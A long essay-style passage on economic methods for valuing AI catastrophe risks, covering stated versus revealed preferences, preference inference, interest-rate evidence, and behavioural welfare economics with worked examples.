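These ratios come from goods that an experimenter can hand over, and an experimenter can't hand over a world without AI catastrophe. If the ratios did apply to the Deepwater Horizon survey, its estimate of $17.2 billion would fall to $12.7 billion (dividing by 1.35) or $5.7 billion (dividing by 3). Even the smaller correction may be too large, because the researchers tried hard to convince respondents that their votes might cost them money.

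The bias matters less for comparisons between two harms. In the invented choice experiment on AI outcomes, respondents valued avoiding outcome L (the permanent end of elected government) at $480 per household. If a real tax would affect their choices three times as much as the hypothetical one did, the true figure is $160. But the estimate that they consider L as bad as 60,000 deaths would stay the same, because it does not depend on the tax. It would be wrong only if they exaggerated their concern for elections and their concern for deaths to different degrees.

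For the value of a statistical life, however, stated values are lower than inferred ones. In 2006 Ikuho Kochi, Bryan Hubbell and Randall Kramer pooled 197 estimates from 40 studies. Those based on wages averaged about $9.6 million per life, and those based on surveys about $2.8 million. If the methods differed only in that survey respondents can exaggerate without paying, the surveys should have given the higher figure.

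The wage studies and surveys also cover different people and different risks. Wage studies cover people who work for pay, often in dangerous industries, while surveys can include pensioners and cover road accidents or pollution. Journals may also favour wage studies that find a clear premium for danger, which would raise the published average. So the factor of 3.4 doesn't measure how much the same person's answers and choices would differ over the same risk.

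### Five reasons for the gap

Survey respondents often don't have to give anything up to back their answers. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' survey wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction. For a household earning $80,000 a year, that share would be $8,800. A respondent could have answered sincerely and still vote against a tax of that size, since nobody had asked her what she would give up to pay it.

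Choices may rest on wrong beliefs. Suppose a man installs asbestos insulation for ordinary pay because he thinks the dust is harmless. A researcher who knows the true death rate, and assumes he does too, will conclude that he places almost no value on his life. If she asks him instead, he may say he would never take a deadly job for that money.

People also make mistakes when they know the facts. In an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, the last digits of participants' social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate, even though they could end up having to buy them. Similarly, what people do online may not show what they value. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton et al., 2022) reports that many platforms have stopped using people's ratings to choose what to recommend, because past behaviour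 predicts future behaviour better. But someone may wish she hadn't watched a video even if the platform was right that she would click on it.

Stated and inferred values may also differ because people answer surveys as citizens but buy as consumers. The philosopher Mark Sagoff asked students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Most had no wish to camp in the wilderness and would happily have visited the resort, but they strongly opposed building it. Sagoff argued that consumers ask what they want for themselves, while citizens ask what their community should do, and that we can't answer the second question by measuring how much people spend on ski passes.

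In Cooper and colleagues' gambles, most respondents were more cautious when choosing a policy for society than a treatment for themselves, which supports part of this. But Sagoff's students could have given their answers with a single set of values. Someone can prefer an untouched valley to a resort and still prefer skiing to staying at home once the resort is there. Buying a ski pass reveals only the second preference, because one customer's refusal would not bring the valley back.

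The same is true of any shared risk that one person can't change. A commuter may drive to work every day and vote for a law that would make all cars cleaner and more expensive. Leaving her car at home would take her an extra hour a day and make no noticeable difference to the air. The law would cost her money but clean the air she breathes. Neither choice is a mistake, and she can make both without being more public-spirited when she votes than when she drives.

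Which measurement to trust depends on which of these reasons applies. If survey answers have no consequences for the respondent, that is a reason to trust behaviour instead, while wrong beliefs and mistakes are reasons to doubt behaviour. When a risk is shared, a person's behaviour may be rational and still contain no information about how bad they think the outcome is.

### One choice, many possible values

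It is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone which of these explanations is right. Suppose a roofer will move to taller buildings for an extra $1,000 a year, but not for less. If he weighs money against danger correctly, then

$1,000 = q × v

where q is the extra yearly risk of death that he believes he is taking and v is his value of a statistical life. Researchers observe the $1,000 but neither q nor v, and many pairs fit.

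| Extra risk he believes he is taking | Value of a statistical life that fits |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |

Observing more of his job choices may not help. If he always believes the risk is a tenth of its true size, he will accept a tenth of the pay that an informed person with his values would demand. He will then make the same choices as an informed person who values his own life a tenth as much. Researchers who use official accident statistics for q cannot tell which of the two he is.

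Even if the researchers learn what he believes, his choice may still reflect a mistake. Suppose he correctly puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 but gives danger only half the weight he would give it on reflection. The equation becomes $1,000 = 0.5 × q × v, so his value of a statistical life is $20 million, but the researchers would calculate $10 million because they can't infer the 0.5 from his choice.

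In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this for machine learning, where researchers try to have computers infer people's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both.

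Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. For any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it regardless of what the person wants, and this planner fits every reward function equally well. The theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so collecting more behavioural data cannot, on its own, identify the person's reward function.

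The consequences could be serious for a machine that tries to act on people's values. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

Scientists usually deal with having too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Some of the simplest pairs turned out to be absurd. Applied to the roofer, they are:

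- he wants nothing at all, and his planner just produces the things he does;
- he wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and always succeeds;
- he wants to do anything except what he does at each moment, and always fails.

Simplicity can't establish even that the roofer wants to live, because any sensible account of him has a reversed version that is about equally simple. In the sensible account, he wants money and safety and pursues them with ordinary human errors. In the reversed version, he wants poverty and death, but his planner turns every wish into its opposite before he acts.

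Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. They offer evidence for this conjecture but don't prove it. Even without it, the mirror-image account shows that simplicity alone can't tell us which account is right.

To get further, researchers need to assume something about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is that people who walk off a cliff in the dark did not want to fall. People make such judgements about one another all the time and mostly agree, so the theorem doesn't mean that values are unknowable. Economists who study wages assume that workers weigh risks sensibly, which is also a normative assumption.

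People agree less about which choices are rational when the gambles are unfamiliar. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people give inconsistent weight to a 1% chance of winning nothing. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A person who refuses any AI system with a 1% chance of causing catastrophe may be making an error about small probabilities or expressing a firm value. Observers who disagree about the Allais paradox will probably also disagree about which of these she is doing.

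The theorem also applies to surveys, because answering a question is a kind of behaviour. A respondent who says that extinction would be terrible might be lying or might have misread the question. Researchers who take her at her word are assuming that people usually say what they think, which is a reasonable assumption for most questions.

### What asking about beliefs can repair

Researchers can at least find out what people believe by asking them. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued for doing this routinely. Economists had long distrusted what people say about themselves, so they observed choices and assumed that everyone had accurate expectations. Manski pointed out that the same choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. He wanted surveys to ask for probabilities as percentages, because "fairly likely" means different things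 to different people. Researchers would then analyse the answers together with the choices.

Asking the roofer how large the extra risk is would show which row of the table applies to him. If he says 1 in 100,000, his value of a statistical life is $100 million and he lacks information. If he says 1 in 1,000, the value is $1 million.

Manski reviewed surveys showing that most people are willing to give probabilities, and that their answers often vary sensibly with their circumstances. But people round heavily, and some say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. The problem is worse for tiny risks. Someone who can't tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 may give either answer, and the choice would change the value researchers calculate tenfold. Reported beliefs about catastrophe can also shift with the questions around them. For example, Coleman and colleagues' training in expected value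 reasoning lowered people's estimates of the chance of extinction without telling them anything new about it.

Asking people what they believe also can't show how well they use those beliefs. A smoker can accurately state the risk of lung cancer and still be unable to quit. Researchers who know the smoker's beliefs still need a normative assumption to decide whether smoking reflects the smoker's values or is a mistake.

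### Why using AI does not mean accepting the risk

Many people use AI even though they tell pollsters that it might threaten human survival. Their use of AI doesn't show that they don't mean what they say, or that they think the benefits are worth the risk.

Suppose a woman gets $500 worth of benefit a year from a chatbot. She believes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone this year if people keep using it, and no chance if everyone stops. She also believes that her own use makes no difference to the risk.

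| | Everyone else uses AI | Everyone else stops |
|---|---|---|
| She uses AI | $500 benefit, 1% risk | $500 benefit, no risk |
| She stops | No benefit, 1% risk | No benefit, no risk |

A person who uses the chatbot is $500 better off, whatever others do. Yet she may much prefer everyone to stop using it than to carry on. Even counting only the risk to herself, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to her at $10 million per statistical life, or 200 times what she gets from the chatbot.

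In general, she will use AI if

b > d × C

where b is the benefit to her, d is how much her own use raises the probability of catastrophe, and C is how bad the catastrophe would be in her eyes, expressed in money. If d is zero, the right-hand side is zero for every finite C. Her use of AI is then compatible with thinking that extinction would be a minor nuisance, or that it would be worse than anything else that could happen.

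A critic could reply that each user adds slightly to the risk, because subscriptions pay for the next model. Suppose a billion people use AI and each contributes equally to the 1% risk. Then d is 1 in 100 billion, and avoiding the danger she adds to her own life is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. But she adds the same danger to the lives of 8 billion other people. If she valued each of those lives as much as her own, avoiding the total danger would be worth $800,000 to her, and she should stop using AI.

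On these assumptions, her continued use of AI implies that she gives a stranger's life less than about 1/1,600 of the weight she gives her own ($500 ÷ $800,000). That describes how she treats strangers, not how bad she thinks extinction would be for her or for the world. The assumption of equal shares is also doubtful. Losing one customer would probably not delay any model by a day, because companies can raise money from investors and other people may use the computing power she frees up.

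Researchers could ask each user how likely she thinks catastrophe is as things stand, if only she stopped using AI, and if everyone stopped. If her first two answers are the same, researchers should not infer anything about C from her use of AI. The difference between her first and third answers shows how much she thinks a collective decision to stop could reduce the risk.

A choice can show whether she accepts the risk only if it changes the risk. The clearest case would be a binding vote on whether everyone must stop. If the proposal passed, she would lose her $500 and escape the 1% risk, and if it failed, she would lose nothing by having voted for it. Voting to carry on while believing the 1% figure would suggest that she puts C below $50,000, far below any usual value for her own life alone. More likely, she doesn't believe the figure, or she expects much more from AI than $500 a year.

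Real votes are imperfect evidence too. One ballot rarely decides a national referendum, so a voter can choose whatever feels right without working out what she would give up. To support the ban, voters also have to believe it would work, and a ban in one country might only move the risk elsewhere.

Other choices with real stakes provide narrower evidence. A family that buys a shelter and a year's supply of food reveals how much it values its own survival, but not how much it would pay to save everybody else. Executives who decide whether to release a dangerous model do affect the shared risk, but their decisions reveal the values of a few people who stand to earn a great deal from the release, not those of the affected population.

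### Reading catastrophe from interest rates

Financial markets combine the choices of millions of people, many with a lot of money at stake. In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using interest rates to find out whether investors expect AI to transform or end the world. They reasoned that people who expect to be either dead or very rich in ten years have little reason to save, so either expectation would make lenders scarce and raise interest rates.

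Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set this out with a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate (after inflation), g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses value, and ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If growth stays at 2% and people come to expect a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate rises from 3% to about 8%.

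In their main calculation, Chow and colleagues assumed that the yearly chance of transformative AI would rise from 2% to 4% over the next few decades. They also assumed that its arrival would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise economic growth to 30%. Their model predicted a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of such AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that markets either did not expect transformative AI within 30 years or were badly wrong.

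Some evidence links interest rates to growth, but almost none links them to extinction. The best evidence Chow and colleagues could find concerned individual deaths. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people who expect to die early invest less, but doesn't show that bond prices would reflect a threat to everybody.

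The main objection is that nobody can profit from being right about extinction. Markets anticipate events because a trader who sees one coming can buy or sell early and profit when other traders catch on. In a discussion collected in *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect all public information), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this can't happen with a sudden AI catastrophe. A trader who bets on one will die before she can collect if she is right, and will lose money and perhaps her job if she is wrong. She could save less, but one person's spending won't move world interest rates.

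Chow and colleagues replied that every bet against the market depends on other people changing their minds later, so the objection would rule out all such bets. They also pointed out that some large investors already talk about superintelligence. Their reply works if the danger grows slowly and visibly, because interest rates could then rise years before anyone dies and early traders could enjoy their gains. It doesn't work if AI kills everyone before most people see it coming. Low interest rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect a slow, visible catastrophe, but very weak evidence about a sudden one.

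Later research has made even the direction of the effect uncertain. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at American government bonds before and after 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

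In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average fall could mean that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or that they lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Or AI might be shifting wealth towards rich people who save more, or improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer. The same prices are consistent with all of these explanations, much as the roofer's $1,000 is consistent with many values of his life.

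Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though AI raises growth from 2% to 11%. So interest rates could stay low while investors expected enormous change. Rates have risen, but AI does not seem to be the reason. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, estimate that the underlying American real rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over all the days around AI news combined, their four estimates of that rate fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points.

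Even if the original test worked perfectly, it could not distinguish people who expect AI to go well from people who expect it to go badly. When Chow and colleagues raised the assumed chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Expecting a disaster that leaves survivors may instead lower rates, because people save more to protect themselves.

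The test also doesn't measure how bad people think extinction would be. Someone deciding whether to save another dollar considers how likely she is to be alive to spend it and how useful it will be then. If she is dead, the dollar is useless to her, however bad she thinks extinction is. So two people who both expect a 5% chance of extinction will save the same amount, other things being equal, even if one cares only about her own death and the other thinks losing all future generations would be a million times worse.

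## Judging welfare when choices are inconsistent

Economists usually infer what is better for a person from what she chooses. If she orders a salad when she could have had a sandwich, they conclude that the salad is better for her. The inference fails if she orders the sandwich whenever it comes first on the menu. The order of the menu changes neither dish, so her choices are inconsistent and don't show which is better for her.

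Behavioural welfare economics tries to judge people's welfare when their choices are inconsistent. Surveys about catastrophe need its methods because their results depend so much on how questions are framed. In Schubert and colleagues' study, for example, a short reminder doubled the share of British respondents who found extinction uniquely bad. Some economists model people's mistakes and estimate their size. Others rely only on the choices that no frame reverses, which requires fewer assumptions but leaves some questions open.

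### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the frame. The frame could be the order of the options, which one is the default, or a number that someone mentions beforehand. Their rule for comparing two options x and y is:

x is unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

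The rule covers every frame and every set of options that contains both x and y. The person doesn't have to choose x each time, because she may sometimes prefer a third option.

To apply the rule, researchers have to decide what belongs to the options and what belongs to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner makes the decision for the person choosing. A car's colour is part of the option because the car stays the same colour if the planner picks it. A salesman's pitch to that person is part of the frame because it plays no part in the planner's decision. Some people may find 10,000 deaths worse if an AI system acts alone than if terrorists use one. Whether the system acted alone is part of the outcome, since it doesn't depend on who decides. The order in which a question mentions the deaths is part of the frame.

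A ranking is little use to a government if it goes in a circle, with x better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. Bernheim and Rangel proved that their rule can't produce such a circle. If it did, a person offered all three options couldn't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. She would choose nothing, but the theory assumes that people choose something from every set. The same argument rules out longer circles.

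The proof depends on including choices from larger sets. Someone offered two options at a time may choose x over y, y over z, and z over x. If she then picks x from all three, z is no longer unambiguously better than x, because she has chosen x when z was available. The other two rankings still hold, but x and z are unranked relative to each other.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks as many pairs as possible without contradicting any choice that researchers have accepted as a guide to welfare. A rule that ranked more pairs would have to rank some x above some y even though the person sometimes chose y when she could have had x, which would imply that she was wrong.

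### Three outcomes under two frames

Outcome D is again 10,000 deaths with institutions intact, and outcome L is the permanent end of elected government without any deaths. In a milder outcome, M, an AI system causes 60 deaths and institutions survive. A respondent says which outcome she would prefer under two frames that describe the same three outcomes. In one frame she first reads about the lives of several victims, and in the other she first reads about later generations who have never voted. Her answers are invented.

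| Outcomes offered | Her choice after reading about victims | Her choice after reading about later generations |
|---|---|---|
| M or D | M | M |
| M or L | M | M |
| D or L | L | D |
| M, D or L | M | M |

M is unambiguously better than both D and L, because she never chooses either of them when M is available. The ranking of D and L is undecided, because the frame reverses her choice between them. This doesn't mean she finds them equally bad. If she did, L with one extra death would be worse than D, but her answers don't support that either.

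The rankings that hold in both frames are enough to criticise a law. Under California's SB 53, the 60 deaths in M can count as a catastrophe but L by itself can't, even though this respondent considers L worse than M in both.

Researchers can also put limits on her trade-off rate between deaths and self-government. Suppose she finds L as bad as 8,000 deaths after reading about victims, and as bad as 200,000 after reading about later generations. An outcome with fewer than 8,000 deaths is then unambiguously better than L, and one with more than 200,000 is unambiguously worse. D's death toll is between these two numbers, so D is neither unambiguously better nor unambiguously worse than L.

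The same method gives limits on willingness to pay. In a later article, Bernheim describes a man with two football tickets whose lowest selling price is $50 in some frames and $60 in others. Having the tickets therefore makes him better off by $50 to $60.

For a policy, the lower limit is the highest price a person would pay in every frame, and the upper limit is the highest price she would pay in at least one frame. Suppose a household would pay up to $60 a year to protect the power grid when asked about blackouts, and up to $90 when asked about AI attacks. If all 100 million households in a country give these answers, the protection is worth between $6 billion and $9 billion a year. It is worth having if it costs $5 billion a year and not if it costs $10 billion, but at $7 billion we can't tell from these answers.

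A single careless answer can turn a clear ranking into an undecided one. The logit formula used in choice experiments gives every option some chance of being chosen, so if researchers repeated their questions often enough, hardly any ranking would stay clear. Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with ignoring rare exceptions. Researchers can invent endless variations of a frame, so they have no neutral way to count how often a choice occurs. And a rare frame may be the one in which people best understand their options.

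### Discarding uninformed choices

A better reason to ignore a choice is that the person misunderstood it. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to the UK who look left, step into the road and are hit by traffic coming from the right. Nobody concludes from this that the visitors wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would discard any choice in which a person is wrong about the available options, for example because she forgot or overlooked a fact. Because the rule then has fewer choices to satisfy, it may settle more comparisons and cannot settle fewer.

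Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim avoids this circularity by defining a mistake as a choice in which the person misunderstands her options or their consequences, despite having the information she needs, and would choose differently if she understood them. The second condition matters because people sometimes misunderstand their options but still choose what they would have chosen if they had understood them.

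Researchers can test understanding with factual questions and discard answers that rest on errors. The ranking of D and L then depends on which answer they discard. Suppose the respondent who read about victims thought that elections would return after ten years. If researchers discard the answers that rested on this error, only her choice of D over L remains, and D becomes unambiguously better. If she instead misread 10,000 deaths as 1,000 in the other frame, they would discard that answer and L would become better.

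Describing the same option in two ways can also reveal misunderstandings. Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi compared what people would pay for two kinds of investment, such as $10 that grows by 6% a day for 15 days and a promise of $24 in 15 days. These two are worth almost exactly the same. If someone values them differently and fails a test on compound interest, researchers have grounds to discard her valuation of the first. Researchers could use the same method for risk. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year for 20 years adds up to about 18%, and a person who accepts the first description but rejects the second may not know that they are equivalent.

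Teaching people the facts may not be enough to improve their choices. In the investment study, lessons on compound interest improved people's knowledge and made them value the investments more highly, but their decisions were no better on average. The motivational parts of the lessons, not the explanations, had changed their behaviour. Researchers who explain AI risks to respondents could have the same problem.

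They also have to show that a misunderstanding occurred. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax, and they treated purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistakes. Bernheim objects that the shoppers knew about the tax when asked. The new tags may have made them mind more that some of their money goes to the government, in which case neither choice was a mistake. He thinks people may have no overall ranking of their options until a question makes them work one out, and that they can weigh the same facts differently each time.

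### Who decides what counts as misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel let the researcher first decide which choices to exclude as suspect and explain why. Critics can challenge that decision and check how the conclusions change if those choices are put back. Evidence about attention, memory and knowledge should then settle any dispute.

Asking the respondent which of her answers to respect gives her another choice, which is also framed in a particular way, and her reply may conflict with what she says when asked again. Giving her later answer priority would assume that it was the better one.

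The researcher's discretion is a serious problem if they work for a company that wants to release a risky model. The company could dismiss every refusal of a 1% risk as confusion about small probabilities. A regulator could limit this by requiring companies to publish, before the survey begins, their factual questions and the answers that would disqualify a respondent.

Bernheim's definition does not allow researchers to discard an answer because they disagree with the respondent's values. If she understands that L is permanent and still prefers it to D, she isn't mistaken. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends a weaker presumption in favour of people's choices, which can be overridden when the ends they choose make their lives go less well, for example if they die early and get too little in return. The weaker presumption could protect people from bad choices they fully understand, but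 somebody would have to decide what makes a life go well.

### Using people whose choices do not change

The examples so far assume that researchers see the same person's choices in several frames. But in most surveys each respondent sees only one frame, and asking her again in another could affect her answer. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what researchers can still learn about a whole population.

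Suppose researchers randomly assign respondents to read one of the two texts. 70% choose D over L after reading about later generations, but only 50% do after reading about victims. Suppose also that nobody chooses D because of the text about victims or L because of the text about later generations.

Those who choose D after reading about victims would then also choose it after reading about later generations, so 50% always choose D. By the same reasoning, the 30% who choose L after reading about later generations always choose L. The choice of the remaining 20% depends on which text they read.

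| Group | After later generations | After victims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose D | D | D | 50% |
| Always choose L | L | L | 30% |
| Switch | D | L | 20% |

Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose consistently choose what they prefer. Of the 80% who are consistent, 62.5% (50 ÷ 80) prefer D. The switchers' choices don't show what they prefer. If none of them prefers D, 50% of the whole population does, and if all of them do, the figure is 70%.

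To apply the 62.5% figure to everyone, researchers must assume that whether people switch is unrelated to which outcome they prefer. In that case, 62.5% of the switchers also prefer D, which adds 12.5 percentage points to the 50% who always choose it. But people with weak preferences may switch more easily. If those who prefer D feel strongly and those who prefer L are almost indifferent, most switchers will prefer L and 62.5% will be too high.

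Goldin and Reck found evidence of such a link in data from an American company's pension plan. In 1998 the company began to enrol new employees automatically unless they opted out, and the share who joined rose from 49% to 86%. About 78% of the consistent employees preferred to join, but this share was higher in groups where more employees were consistent. After adjusting for age, sex, race and pay, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of the employees whose choice followed the default preferred to join, and that 75% of all employees did. A model in which people follow the default when they have little at stake gave an overall share of 69%.

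Researchers can also try to make some respondents less sensitive to the frame. Suppose they give a random half of their sample more time and a clearer layout, and the shares choosing D under the two frames are 62% and 54% in that half, instead of 70% and 50%. Now 54% always choose D, 38% always choose L and only 8% switch. Of the 12% who have become consistent, only a third prefer D (4 points, against 8 for L). Between 54% and 62% of the whole population must prefer D, which rules out 62.5%. This works only if the extra time and clearer layout don't change what people prefer.

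All these calculations also assume that each text moves everyone in the same direction. But a respondent who feels manipulated by the text about victims might choose D in protest. If researchers allow for such people, they can conclude from the original answers only that between 20% and 100% of the population prefer D. They can partly check the assumption by looking for groups that move in the opposite direction, but finding none doesn't prove that every individual moved the same way.

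People who choose consistently can also misunderstand the outcomes. If both texts leave respondents wrongly thinking that elections will return, someone may choose L both times for that reason, and Goldin and Reck's method would count her as truly preferring L. Researchers therefore still need to check that people understand the outcomes.

### How much remains undecided

The main objection to Bernheim and Rangel's rule is that it may leave most comparisons between catastrophes undecided. Few people have thought about whether 10,000 deaths are worse than the end of elections, so many frames could reverse their answers. Testing more frames can leave more pairs undecided but can't settle any unless researchers discard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel warn that choices could become almost useless as a guide if the rule had to cover every conceivable situation.

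Bernheim replies that undecided comparisons reflect what researchers don't know. A rule that always gave an answer would hide this uncertainty. If the undecided range is too wide to be useful, researchers should look for evidence that some of the choices were uninformed.

He adds that the range can be surprisingly small. With Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov, he studied which default contribution is best in company pension plans. Employees behaved as if changing the default were extremely burdensome, but in other frames the burden might almost disappear. This could have left the best default undecided, but the results were similar whichever frame the researchers used, because only employees who actually change the default bear the burden, and for them it was fairly small even in the ordinary frame.

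That example gives little reason to expect the same for AI catastrophes. The frames in the pension study mainly affected a side cost, which few people paid if it was high for them. In the comparison of D and L, frames affect how much people mind the outcomes themselves. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that their rule gives nearly the same answers as standard economics when inconsistencies are small, but surveys about extinction have found large inconsistencies.

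Even so, governments can make many decisions without ranking D and L. If a safety standard makes both less likely at a cost everyone would accept in either frame, it doesn't matter which is worse. But when a government has to choose between a programme against D and an equally effective one against L, the rule gives no answer, and the government has to decide in some other way, such as by a vote.

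Robert Sugden argues for giving up this kind of analysis and instead judging policies by the opportunities they give people. Bernheim (2021) criticises this proposal in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*.

### Whether survey answers count as choices

The rule concerns what people choose, but a respondent who picks L in a survey is choosing an answer, which doesn't bring about L. She may have reasons for that answer unrelated to either outcome, such as wanting to seem principled.

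Bernheim gives choices priority over answers about happiness because people choosing for themselves weigh everything that matters to them to pick the best option, and a government choosing on their behalf has the same task. When people rate their happiness, they may leave out some of what matters to them. For example, a driver at a party may say that wine would make her happier and still choose soda. A survey question that asks people to choose between D and L is closer to a real choice than a happiness rating is, because it asks them to weigh everything about both outcomes.

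For outcomes that nobody gets to choose, Bernheim allows survey answers as evidence of what people would choose if they could. His example is the risk of oil spills, which no ordinary person's choices measurably affect. Researchers would predict the choice from answers to several questions, and perhaps from physical reactions such as changes in blood pressure. Hypothetical answers correlate strongly with real choices, but he advises against taking them at face value because of hypothetical bias.

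Researchers can check such predictions about familiar goods against what people buy. They can't do this for D and L, so they would have to assume a method that works for familiar goods also works for catastrophes.

Excluding survey answers altogether would be worse. If no accepted choice situation contained both D and L, nobody would ever have chosen L when D was available, or D when L was available, so each outcome would count as unambiguously better than the other. Bernheim and Rangel prevent this by requiring the accepted situations to include every finite set of options. For catastrophes, meeting that requirement means relying on predicted choices.

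Researchers could rely less on predictions by giving people a smaller choice with real consequences. For example, a government could let a random sample of citizens divide $100 million between a programme against AI-caused deaths and one against AI-assisted seizures of power, then spend the money as they decided. Their decision would depend partly on which programme they expected to work, so researchers would have to ask about that too.

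## Correcting mistakes and combining surveys with behaviour

When a frame reverses someone's choice between two outcomes, Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves the outcomes unranked. Some economists try to estimate what the person would choose if she made no mistakes. They either correct the mistake themselves, usually with information, or show her the conflict and let her resolve it. Neither approach makes up for the lack of real choices about catastrophes, so other researchers combine survey answers with behaviour, and one group has tried asking a language model.

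### Measuring a mistake by correcting it

In 2010, compact fluorescent bulbs used about a quarter of the electricity of incandescent bulbs and lasted about eight times as long, but Americans had put them in only 28% of the sockets that could take them. Perhaps people disliked the bulbs, which contain mercury and take time to warm up, or didn't realise how much money they could save. To find out, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) ran an experiment with 1,533 Americans, described in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*.

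Each participant had $10 to spend on either one fluorescent bulb or a pack of four incandescents. Both normally cost about $4. Most participants chose between them 15 times at different prices, which showed how much more they would pay for one than for the other. They then read two screens of information and made the 15 choices again. The researchers picked one of each participant's 30 choices at random, sent her what she had chosen and took the price from her $10.

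The treatment group learned that eight years of light costs $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, including electricity. The control group read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings. Learning the costs raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescents, by an average of $2.30. At equal prices, 77% of the treatment group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group.

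Allcott and Taubinsky interpret this with a simple model, in which a buyer chooses the fluorescent bulb if

v − b > p

Here v is how much more the fluorescent bulb is really worth to her, b is how much her mistakes make her underestimate v, and p is how much more the bulb costs. We can infer v − b from her choices before she gets the information. If the information removes her mistakes and has no other effect, we can infer v from her choices afterwards and subtract to find b.

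Allcott and Taubinsky call information that meets this condition a pure nudge, and say that assuming their information meets it may be the greatest weakness of their approach. Participants might, for example, have bought the fluorescent bulb to please the researchers. To check, the researchers also told half of the treatment group about the bulb's drawbacks, mercury and a slow warm-up, which made it less obvious what the researchers might want. The effect was similar in both halves ($2.14 for those told about the drawbacks and $2.49 for the others).

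Once researchers know the size of the mistake, they can judge a policy by what people would want if they were informed. For a subsidy, the mistakes that matter are those of the buyers who switch because of it. The first dollar of subsidy for fluorescent bulbs leads 12.6% of buyers to switch. These buyers thought they preferred incandescents by about 50 cents, but their average mistake was $2.11, so switching makes them $1.61 better off. Averaged over all buyers, the gain is 20 cents each.

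| Change in policy | Buyers who switch | How much they thought they preferred incandescents | Average mistake | Gain or loss per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dollar of subsidy | 12.6% | $0.50 | $2.11 | +$0.20 |
| Second dollar | 5.2% | $1.50 | $2.16 | +$0.03 |
| Third dollar | 2.8% | $2.50 | $3.41 | +$0.03 |
| Fourth dollar | 3.0% | $3.50 | $1.77 | −$0.05 |
| From $4 to $10 | 1.7% | $5 to $9 | $1.77 | −$0.08 |
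| Ban on incandescents | 4.3% | $15 | $1.77 | −$0.57 |

The best subsidy is therefore $3, while a ban would leave buyers 44 cents worse off on average. Most of the loss from a ban falls on the 4.3% who chose incandescents at every price. The $15 figure for them is an assumption, but a ban would still do harm if it were $12 or $20. A ban would be worthwhile if buyers also made some other mistake that the information didn't correct, and that mistake was large enough. Under one rough assumption about such a mistake, a ban would leave buyers $1.22 better off on average.

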